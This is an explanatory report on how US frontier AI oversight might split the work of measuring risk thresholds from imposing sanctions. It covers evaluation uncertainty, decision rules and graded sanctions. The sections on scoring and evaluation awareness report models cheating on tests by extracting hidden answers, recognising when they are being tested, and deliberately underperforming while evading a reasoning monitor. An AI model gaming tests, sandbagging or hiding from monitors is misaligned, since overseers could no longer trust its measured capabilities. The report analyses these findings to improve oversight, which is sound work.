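# Frontier AI oversight: should one body both measure risk thresholds and impose sanctions?

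## What it means to measure a threshold and to enforce it

Frontier AI oversight is the laws, agencies and procedures that governments use to supervise the most capable AI systems. Most schemes follow the same three steps. Someone sets a threshold in advance for how dangerous a model may become before extra duties apply, someone tests whether a given model has reached that threshold, and someone with legal authority acts on the result. This process has fairly wide support, even among the companies it would regulate. People disagree about who should do each step, particularly whether those who run the tests should also be able to fine a company or stop a release.

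### Frontier models, evaluations and thresholds

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable of its time. A statute needs a more precise definition, and current proposals use different criteria. The framework from Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, uses only financial criteria. It applies to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis,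 who runs Google DeepMind, would have a standards body choose a set of benchmarks, update it regularly, and class a model as "Frontier" when it scores high enough.

The Kill Switch bill's limits might well have excluded the incident that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast, the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

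An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do despite its safeguards. For example, an evaluator might ask a model two hundred questions about why a virus culture has failed and compare its answers with those of working virologists. The score depends partly on elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and prompting testers use to bring out the model's full ability, so any single score is somewhat uncertain.

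A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which added duties apply, such as "the model gives a person with no laboratory training real help in making a biological weapon". A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as (with invented numbers) "releasing this model must not add more than one chance in 100,000 per year of an attack that kills a thousand people".

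Capability and risk thresholds can give different results once a developer adds a safeguard. Suppose a company takes a model that is above the capability threshold and adds a filter that refuses nearly every question about pathogens. The model is still above that threshold because its underlying ability has not changed. The risk may have fallen below the limit, but it may not have if users can easily get round the filter or a thief can copy the model and remove the filter. Capability is easier to test. Risk is closer to what the public cares about, but estimating it requires assumptions about attackers, safeguards and patterns of use that no test of the model alone can supply. Anthropic leans towards risk, since its list of grounds on which an agency might act against a developer includes a significant risk of catastrophic harm that remains after the developer's safeguards.

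### Four functions, and one model that passes through them

Overseeing frontier AI through risk thresholds involves four separate jobs: setting the threshold, measuring the model's risk, deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold, and imposing sanctions. A hypothetical example, in which a company called Larkfield develops a model called Heron, shows where each job ends and the next begins.

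**Setting the threshold.** After a legislature passes a statute on biological risk, an agency picks a 100-point exam in planning and troubleshooting laboratory work and sets the threshold at 60, roughly where trained graduate students score. If untrained volunteers average 60 or more with a model's help, its developer must add stronger filters, tighten security and hold back general release until someone outside the company has checked both. Choosing 60 is a judgment about how much danger people should accept, which experiments can inform but not settle.

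**Measuring.** Evaluators get access to Heron before its release and test it with forty volunteers, who score 63 on average. After allowing for the small sample and for differences between volunteers, the evaluators put the plausible range at 57 to 69. The measurement is complete once they record the method, the score and the range.

**Making the finding.** An official must decide whether Heron has crossed the line. Its score is above 60, but the range around it extends below 60. Larkfield objects that the volunteers had more scientific schooling than the rule assumes, and that its filter would have blocked most of the useful answers. The official therefore has to settle who gets the benefit of the doubt, whether these volunteers fit the rule, and whether filters count. (Filters are a major consideration under a risk threshold but don't count under a capability threshold.) Statistics help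 with some of this, but the finding is a legal act that Larkfield can challenge. Here the official finds that Heron has crossed the line.

A developer that crosses a threshold by building a very capable model commits no offence if it meets every added duty. But a finding can also concern the developer's conduct. If Larkfield had released Heron to the public without the outside check, the official would have found a breach of duty as well as a crossing.

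**Sanctioning.** The authority can request information, issue a warning or an order, impose a fine, or ban deployment, in increasing order of severity. Larkfield has been open about its results and has not released Heron, so the authority orders a sixty-day delay while the company improves the filter. If Larkfield had hidden the result and released Heron, the same score of 63 would have supported a heavy fine.

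Everyday speech does not distinguish these jobs. "The regulator found the model dangerous" could refer to the score, the official's decision or the delay. The distinction matters because each job can go wrong in a different way. The evaluators can get the score wrong. The official can misjudge a sound score, for instance by ignoring its uncertainty range. An authority can respond too harshly or too weakly to a finding that nobody disputes.

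### Three ways to divide the work

In most proposals, a legislature or a public agency sets the threshold, sometimes with help from industry. They differ mainly in who performs the other three functions.

In a *combined body*, one authority measures, makes the finding and imposes the sanction. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, comes close. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external deployment, and would let the Secretary of Commerce block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft also gives new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that already evaluates frontier models. Whether this counts as one body depends on how separate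 the law keeps the evaluators from the Secretary. Rules that separate those who investigate from those who decide within a single authority are called internal separation of functions, and a combined body with strict rules of this kind starts to resemble two bodies.

In a *separated design*, one public body measures and another decides on sanctions. Britain already has the measuring body, the UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates frontier models but cannot sanction anyone. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, would give CAISI a similar role. Under its central provision, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI would run mandatory evaluations of the most capable models and recommend mitigations, but would neither approve nor block a deployment. A second authority would need the power to act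 on CAISI's reports. The Department of Homeland Security could be that authority, since the Kill Switch bill would let it order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. However, the bill makes an incident the trigger for such an order, not a test result.

The third arrangement uses *accredited evaluators under a public enforcer*. Private organisations licensed or otherwise approved by a public authority do the measuring, while the authority makes the finding and imposes any sanction. Hashim and colleagues report that two of the current bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, rely on independent verification organisations for the testing, under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. MONITOR also requires approval before any release of an advanced model.

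| Design | Sets the threshold | Measures | Makes the finding | Sanctions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined body | Legislature in outline, the body in detail | The body | The body | The body | SAFE AI Act (draft): government evaluators test, the Commerce Secretary can block |
| Separated design | Legislature or a public agency | A public evaluator | A second public authority | The second public authority | OpenAI's blueprint, for the measuring half: CAISI evaluates and recommends but cannot block |
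| Accredited evaluators | Legislature or the public enforcer | Approved private organisations | The public enforcer | The public enforcer | MONITOR Act (bill): independent organisations test, a Commerce regulator approves release |

If one body does both jobs, the people who ran the test, who know best what it means, need not persuade a second agency before acting. The worry is that an authority that will have to defend a ban in court, or would rather avoid imposing one, has a reason to favour one reading of a borderline score. Splitting the work between two public bodies weakens that reason, but can leave neither obliged to act on an alarming result. Private evaluators can add staff and skill that governments lack, but somebody has to pay them. Anthropic, which favours independent evaluation, warns of companies shopping around for the least demanding evaluator, and concedes that a mature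 supply of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

### How the choice became urgent in 2026

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that self-regulation would probably fall short, and suggested that governments either empower a supervisory authority to identify and sanction non-compliance or license frontier models. It also called for outside experts to scrutinise models, but did not say how their measurements should reach the authority. For some time this mattered little at the federal level in the United States, because federal oversight stayed voluntary. By the middle of 2026, as OpenAI notes in its blueprint, developers had partnered with CAISI on evaluations before release, and California, New York and Illinois had adopted frontier AI measures. The federal government still had no agreed process for turning a worrying test result into a restriction.

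An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up classified benchmarks under the National Security Agency and a window for government review before release, which Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes as voluntary in form but institutionally substantial. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order also disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements. The government still intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called this improvised regulation, driven by fears about cyberattacks. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) described an administration fumbling towards ever more drastic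 uses of state power without a coherent strategy.

The first proposals came in June, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal governance, according to Lawfare. Hassabis published his essay on 14 July. Three days later, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

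The three company heads each chose an existing institution as a model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic chose the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Hassabis chose the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees American brokers under federal supervision. According to Axios, Sam Altman of OpenAI chose the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

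These comparisons are a poor guide to who would test and who would enforce. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes qualified third parties running the tests and a government agency holding the power to block, which is the accredited-evaluator design, although the aviation comparison suggests a combined body. Hassabis's standards body fits none of the three designs neatly, since an organisation funded mostly by industry would write the tests and help to run them, and passing would eventually become a condition of entry to the American market. OpenAI's nuclear comparison concerns an international forum, whereas its blueprint for domestic law gives the evaluator no power to block. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the evaluator's lack of blocking power as the sharpest difference between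 OpenAI's plan and Anthropic's.

In September the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump. It is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The accord provides for private measurement but no public enforcer, so it falls short of all three designs.

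Congress may go further. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44 in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and will take control of both chambers in January 2027. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service, adding to the SAFE draft and the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who should test them. AP found no clear consensus on which core ideas could reach final legislation, and Trump has resisted measures that might hinder the industry.

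Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three but see its timetable as its biggest weakness. Even if it passed quickly, most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months, while the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency power to halt a model. During that time, the United States could have a sanction in force without most of the testing regime that is supposed to inform it.

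## How a threshold crossing is measured, and how uncertain the result is

In the Heron example, evaluators ran one exam and reported a score of 63 with a range around it. A real measurement takes more steps. First, someone writes the threshold and chooses tasks that stand in for the danger. Evaluators then try to bring out the model's full ability, run it inside test software and score its output. Finally, the harm the model could do is inferred from the score. A developer or a regulator can reasonably dispute any of these steps, and in several cases in 2026 a single choice of method changed the result by much more than ordinary statistical error would.

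### The wording of the threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, uses two capability levels. A model at "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical" also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

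On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach this level. It released the model two days later. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes expert-led tests in which Astra built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Whether these count as "many" systems is debatable. OpenAI did not argue that two systems were too few, but a developer facing a regulator's order probably would.

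Other developers often define their thresholds more loosely. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A body enforcing such a threshold would have to decide what those words meant as it applied them.

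The American executive order of June 2026 uses a classified benchmark to determine which models are "covered". Participating developers are asked to share these models with the government up to 30 days early. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order gives no public definition of the term. Outsiders therefore cannot check how precise the threshold is.

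### The choice of proxy tasks

Defining a threshold as a score, such as "60 points on this exam", makes its meaning clear, but people can still dispute whether the exam reflects the danger. Evaluators cannot let volunteers build a pathogen to see whether a model helps, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer and which they believe depend on the same skills.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out the reasoning for biology. OpenAI hypothesises that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the kind of knowledge that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. It therefore runs four question-based tests of those skills and compares the model with human experts. Three of them show how much the details vary:

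| Test | Questions | Source of the threshold | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | Roughly the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | 108 | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | The experts' most common answer to each question | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |

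After OpenAI adjusted for refusals, Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests, and the company treats the model as High in biology as a precaution. It says that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and that laboratory studies with people may change the conclusion. A developer could object that answering written questions better than a virologist is very different from getting a novice through months of bench work, while a regulator could object that the four tests cover only one obstacle and that a model might help an attacker in a way nobody thought to test.

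The tasks may also have leaked into the model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Concerned about leakage, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. New tasks make memorisation a less likely explanation, but they are slow to produce, and with only 20 of them, chance can affect the score a lot.

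### Elicitation and test software

When a model fails a task, either it lacks the ability or the testers did not bring the ability out. OpenAI therefore treats its capability results as a lower bound, since better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more. A regulator can always argue that a determined attacker would try harder than the evaluators did. A developer can argue that testers who remove a model's refusals and give it unlimited computing time are measuring a product that no customer can buy. The developer's argument is much stronger under a risk threshold than under a capability threshold.

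The test software, or harness, feeds tasks to the model, passes its actions back and controls what it can remember. The clearest 2026 example of its effect on scores comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test unrelated to weapons in which the player has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar turn-based games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

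In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how long the model reasons. At the same "high" setting, the gap is wider, with 54.8% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness. If a law had set a threshold at 80%, whether Astra crossed it would have depended only on the choice of harness.

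Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. ARC Prize now publishes both, using the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions and the adapter to see what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. The adapter score seems more relevant to a danger threshold, because attackers will use whatever features they can get. But using it also lets the company being tested help design the test. In July, OpenAI objected to the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored too low on it. If a high score had meant a delayed release, OpenAI would have had a strong incentive to defend that harness.

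Careless readers can also compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% spread widely alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

### Scoring

Even with the tasks and the harness fixed, evaluators still have to decide what counts as a success. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, faced this decision in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same kind of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it included code in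 its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests.

METR (2026) calculated the result three ways:

- Counting each attempt to cheat as a failure, which is METR's usual practice, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving those attempts out gave about 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data at all.
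- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

There is a case for each method. Counting the attempts as failures seems right if the aim is to measure honest software work, because a model that steals the answer has not done the task. If the aim is to measure danger, breaking into the test environment is itself a worrying skill, and scoring the attempt as zero hides it. Dropping the attempts avoids both problems but removes the hardest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, mainly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests on the evaluators' wider judgment and partly on the developer's own data.

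These intervals can be wide even when cheating isn't the cause. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes.

Refusals cause a similar difficulty. On many questions in the tacit-knowledge test in the table above, Astra declined to answer or gave only a safe partial answer. It scores 63.33% if those responses count as failures and 90.00% if they count as successes, so the scoring choice determines whether it crosses the 80% threshold. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper bound, reasoning that a model may know what it declines to tell. A developer with a release at stake could fairly object that nobody knows whether the withheld answers were right.

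### Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance

All of this assumes that the model behaves in a test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Depending on the model, a test transcript was rated as more test-like than a real one between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Within each of the three commercial model families in the study, the newest model did best.

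The study shows that models can tell tests from real use when asked, but not whether they act on that distinction unprompted. Just as results can depend on the harness, these depended partly on which company's model had produced the real-use transcripts, enough to change the ranking of the models under test.

Some evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reviews studies which found that models that mention being tested also refuse more and get inflated safety scores. In other experiments, altering the internal signals linked to awareness changed models' willingness to comply with harmful requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify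 which kind of awareness was measured. Awareness can also make a model look less safe than it is, since a model that believes it is in a simulation may misbehave because it expects no consequences.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage over three days. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. OpenAI partly addressed this problem with its own simulation of about 54,000 coding tasks, in which Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model's reasoning showed signs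 of test awareness, Astra still took about 57% fewer. This check cannot exclude cases where a model is aware of the test but doesn't write it down.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is a more direct threat to a capability threshold. A model that hides its ability on a dangerous-skills test could score below a threshold it would otherwise cross. One idea for catching it comes from clinical psychology. A person who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test scores at chance, so someone who scores well below chance must know the right answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found a weakness in this method. Small models told to do badly favoured certain answer positions instead of steering away from the correct answers.

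OpenAI tried reading the model's reasoning instead. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when testers told it to underperform. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. Because testers instructed Astra to underperform, the result shows that it can sandbag but isn't evidence that it does so on its own. Still, a drop of about 16 points would be enough to take a model from well above many thresholds to below them.

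### From a score to a risk

For a capability threshold, measurement can stop at the model's test score. A risk threshold also requires an estimate of the expected harm, and this is the weakest step. Suppose an analyst estimates expected deaths per year by multiplying four numbers: how many people would attempt an attack, what share would get past the safeguards, how much the model raises each attempt's chance of success, and how many people a successful attack would kill. Testing the model mainly helps estimate the third number. If each number could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be off by a factor of 81 in either direction.

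Nuclear engineers have long made estimates of this kind. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that the method transfers badly to AI because it assumes engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, whereas a general-purpose model works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. They also note that the EU's code of practice calls on developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, although experts don't agree on what that is. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list unsolved problems at every stage of risk management, from setting criteria to reducing the risk.

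At this step, a developer can say that no one has shown a real increase in harm, and a regulator can reply that waiting for attack statistics defeats the threshold's purpose of preventing attacks.

### What a score near the threshold proves

Some of the uncertainty is ordinary sampling error, which statisticians know how to handle. Suppose a rule puts the threshold at 50% of some class of tasks, and a model solves 22 out of 40, or 55%. If the tasks are independent and fairly represent the class, the standard error is

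√(0.55 × 0.45 / 40) ≈ 0.079,

or about 8 percentage points. The score is only 5 points above the threshold, so it lies well within one standard error of it. If every true success rate seemed equally plausible before the test, there is now about a 74% chance that the model's true rate is above 50%. A crossing is more likely than not, but the evidence falls well short of 95% confidence.

To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is on one particular side of the threshold, the score must be at least about 1.645 standard errors away from it, which here is 13 points. Any score between about 37% and 63% is therefore inconclusive at that confidence level. Solving 14 or fewer tasks is a clear pass, solving 26 or more is a clear crossing, and anything from 15 to 25 is unresolved. Adding tasks reduces the error slowly, because halving it takes four times as many. If the true score were 55%, it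 would take about 270 tasks to prove a crossing.

Adding more tasks to a test does not resolve disagreements over method. In OpenAI's 60-question test, the standard error near the 80% threshold is about 5 points, but the choice of how to treat refusals changes the score by almost 27 points. An evaluator who reports only the sampling error in such a case makes the result look much more certain than it is.

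JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, sets out measurement scientists' standard way to decide whether something meets a specification when the measurement is uncertain. It separates the limit in the specification from the limit the inspector applies to the measured value. The gap between them is the guard band. Its width usually depends on the measurement uncertainty, and its direction depends on which mistake the inspector most wants to avoid.

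Under the guide's "guarded acceptance" rule, an item passes only if its measurement is inside the limit by a safe margin. In the 40-task example, the model would have to score below 37% to count as under the threshold, so an uncertain result counts against the developer. Under "guarded rejection", the inspector fails an item only if its measurement is outside the limit by a safe margin, much as police may ticket only drivers whose measured speed is well over the limit. The model would then have to score above 63% to count as over the threshold, and the public bears the risk of an uncertain result. A score of 55% is too high to pass the model under guarded acceptance and too low to fail it under guarded rejection. The guide describes both rules, but someone has to choose which one applies.

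### When to act on an uncertain result

A decision rule makes that choice explicit. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model has crossed the threshold. Let C_FP be the cost of acting when it has not (a false positive), and C_FN the cost of failing to act when it has (a false negative). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because acting is a mistake only if there was no crossing. Holding back has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper option when

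p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

and rearranging gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a crossing costs 20 times as much as acting wrongly, the right-hand side is 1/21, so the authority should act whenever the probability of a crossing is above about 5%. Applied to the 40-task test, different cost ratios give very different answers:

| Relative costs | Act if the probability of a crossing exceeds | Tasks solved (of 40) needed to act | Act on 22? |
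|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 20 times as much as a wrongful action | about 5% | 15 | Yes |
| Both mistakes cost the same | 50% | 21 | Yes |
| A wrongful action costs 4 times as much as a miss | 80% | 23 | No |
| A wrongful action costs 19 times as much as a miss | 95% | 26 | No |

As the last row shows, an authority that refuses to act until it is 95% sure of a crossing acts as if a wrongful restriction were 19 times worse than a missed danger. Some people may believe that about some restrictions, but it would be strange to adopt that ratio unintentionally, just because scientists often use 95%.

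The probability is open to some argument because it depends on what the regulator believed before the test. The figure of 74% assumed no prior view about the model. A regulator who had put the chance of a crossing at one in ten beforehand would put it at about 24% afterward, which is enough to act under the first row but not under the second. METR used this kind of background knowledge, without quantifying it, when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol by the general trend.

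An unnecessary request for more data also does less harm than an unnecessary ban, so the same evidence can be enough to justify the request but not the ban. OpenAI acted in roughly this way with Astra. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model had reached it. It still tightened security at once and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. It concluded that the model was Critical only 25 days later, after further benchmarks and the expert tests. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, it would have spent those weeks working under the old controls on a model it later judged to be Critical.

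Experiments can't determine the cost ratio, because it depends on how much a society values early access to a useful model, how much it fears an attack, and who would bear each loss. A measurer that reports only "crossed" or "not crossed" has to choose a cutoff, which implies a cost ratio, so it makes part of the enforcer's decision. This matters most when the two are separate bodies, because the enforcer may not realise that the measurer has made this choice. The enforcer can avoid the problem by asking for the score, the uncertainty range and the results under other reasonable scoring methods, as METR provided for Sol.

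Fuller reporting can let an enforcer pick whichever of three numbers supports the outcome it already wants, and a developer can do the same in court. A legislature or regulator could prevent much of this by fixing the scoring method, the guard band and the cost ratio before anyone tests the model. A one-word report from the evaluator would then do little harm, because someone with the authority to make the judgment behind it would already have made it publicly.

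## How a measured crossing becomes a graded sanction

The cost comparison that tells an authority whether to act on an uncertain score can also tell it how strongly to act. Take the model that solved 22 of 40 tasks against a threshold of 50%. A regulator with no prior view put the chance of a crossing at 74%, and a sceptical one put it at 24%. If p is that chance, the expected benefit of any response is

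p × (harm averted if the model has crossed) − (1 − p) × (cost if it has not).

Here are invented figures for four responses, in arbitrary units:

| Response | Harm averted if crossed | Cost if not crossed | Expected benefit at 24% | Expected benefit at 74% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request more information | 19 | 1 | 3.8 | 13.8 |
| Require better safeguards | 60 | 15 | 3.0 | 40.5 |
| Delay release by 60 days | 80 | 40 | −11.2 | 48.8 |
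| Ban the model outright | 100 | 300 | −204 | −4.0 |

On these numbers, the sceptic should ask for information, the other regulator should delay the release, and neither should ban the model. If the law allowed only a ban, both would do nothing, even though one of them thinks a crossing is quite likely.

### Why regulators grade their sanctions

Proportion is one reason for a regulator to have several responses available. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, is the best-known account of the other reasons and introduced the enforcement pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, where most cases should end. Above it come warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and finally licence revocation. The regulator starts near the bottom, moves up when a company resists and moves back down when it cooperates.

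Milder sanctions make a regulator's threats more credible. If its only sanction would ruin a company, the regulator will hesitate to use it, and the company knows this. A suspension that costs a company $1 billion but follows only one breach in 100 has an expected cost of $10 million per breach, while a $50 million fine that follows 60 breaches in 100 has an expected cost of $30 million. The drastic sanction still matters because its availability gives companies a reason to settle for a milder one.

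Developers also resist small sanctions less. If every adverse finding led to a ban, a developer would contest all of them and share as little data as possible, whereas it loses little by accepting a minor finding that leads only to another round of tests.

The pyramid fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that the regulator can safely start gently and will deal with the same company many times. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black objected in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that climbing step by step may be unsuitable where the risk is catastrophic, and a model that helps novices make pathogens seems a clear case. Sanctions under the pyramid also depend on how a company behaves, whereas a threshold depends on how dangerous its product is. An AI authority needs to respond to both behavior and danger, because a cooperative developer may have a model that nobody should release and a dishonest one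 may have a harmless model.

### The nuclear Action Matrix

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has graded faults at nuclear power plants by measured risk since 2000. When inspectors find a fault, analysts estimate how much it raised the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core. An increase below 1 in a million is rated green, up to 1 in 100,000 white, up to 1 in 10,000 yellow, and anything higher red.

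Suppose a bad repair disables a backup generator. In the plant's risk model, the probability of core damage is 1 in 100,000 per year with the generator working and 5 in 100,000 without it. If the generator was out for 73 days, a fifth of a year, the added risk is 4 in 100,000 times 0.2, or 8 in a million, and the finding is white. If it was out for twice as long, the finding is yellow. The operator may therefore care a great deal about when the generator failed.

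The NRC combines these colours with performance indicators that plants report themselves, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and enters them all in a table called the Action Matrix. In its 2025 form, the matrix worked roughly as follows:

| Column | What puts a plant there | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All results green | Routine inspection |
| 2 | One or two whites in one area of safety | The operator looks for the root cause and inspectors check its work |
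| 3 | One yellow, or three whites in one area | A broader inspection of causes, including safety culture |
| 4 | One red, several yellows, or serious problems that persist or spread | A plant-wide inspection, usually with formal commitments or orders |
| 5 | A judgment that performance is unacceptable | The plant may not operate |

The colours determine the column almost mechanically, and staff need approval from the agency's top official to depart from the matrix. Officials have the most discretion over the fifth and most severe column, since no set of colours leads to it automatically. The details may be changing, because a May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to revise this process to reduce unnecessary burdens and issue final rules within 18 months.

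The matrix failed badly at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded in 2004 that the NRC's inspections and performance assessments had produced inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant. The NRC did not rate the finding red until more than a year after the discovery. A risk-based ladder can respond only to faults that somebody has found, and it may respond late if the risk takes long to calculate.

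### Prompt corrective action in banking

American bank law goes further and makes some responses compulsory. Under prompt corrective action, which Congress created in 1991, the worst of a bank's capital ratios places it in one of five categories. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the deposit insurance fund lose anything. The table gives two of the ratios, at levels in force since 2015. Smaller banks can opt for a simpler test.

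| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio (capital as a share of total assets) | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, usually within 45 days, and limits on growth |
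| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | At least one further measure, such as selling shares or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | A separate test: tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | (same test) | Receivership or conservatorship, normally within 90 days |

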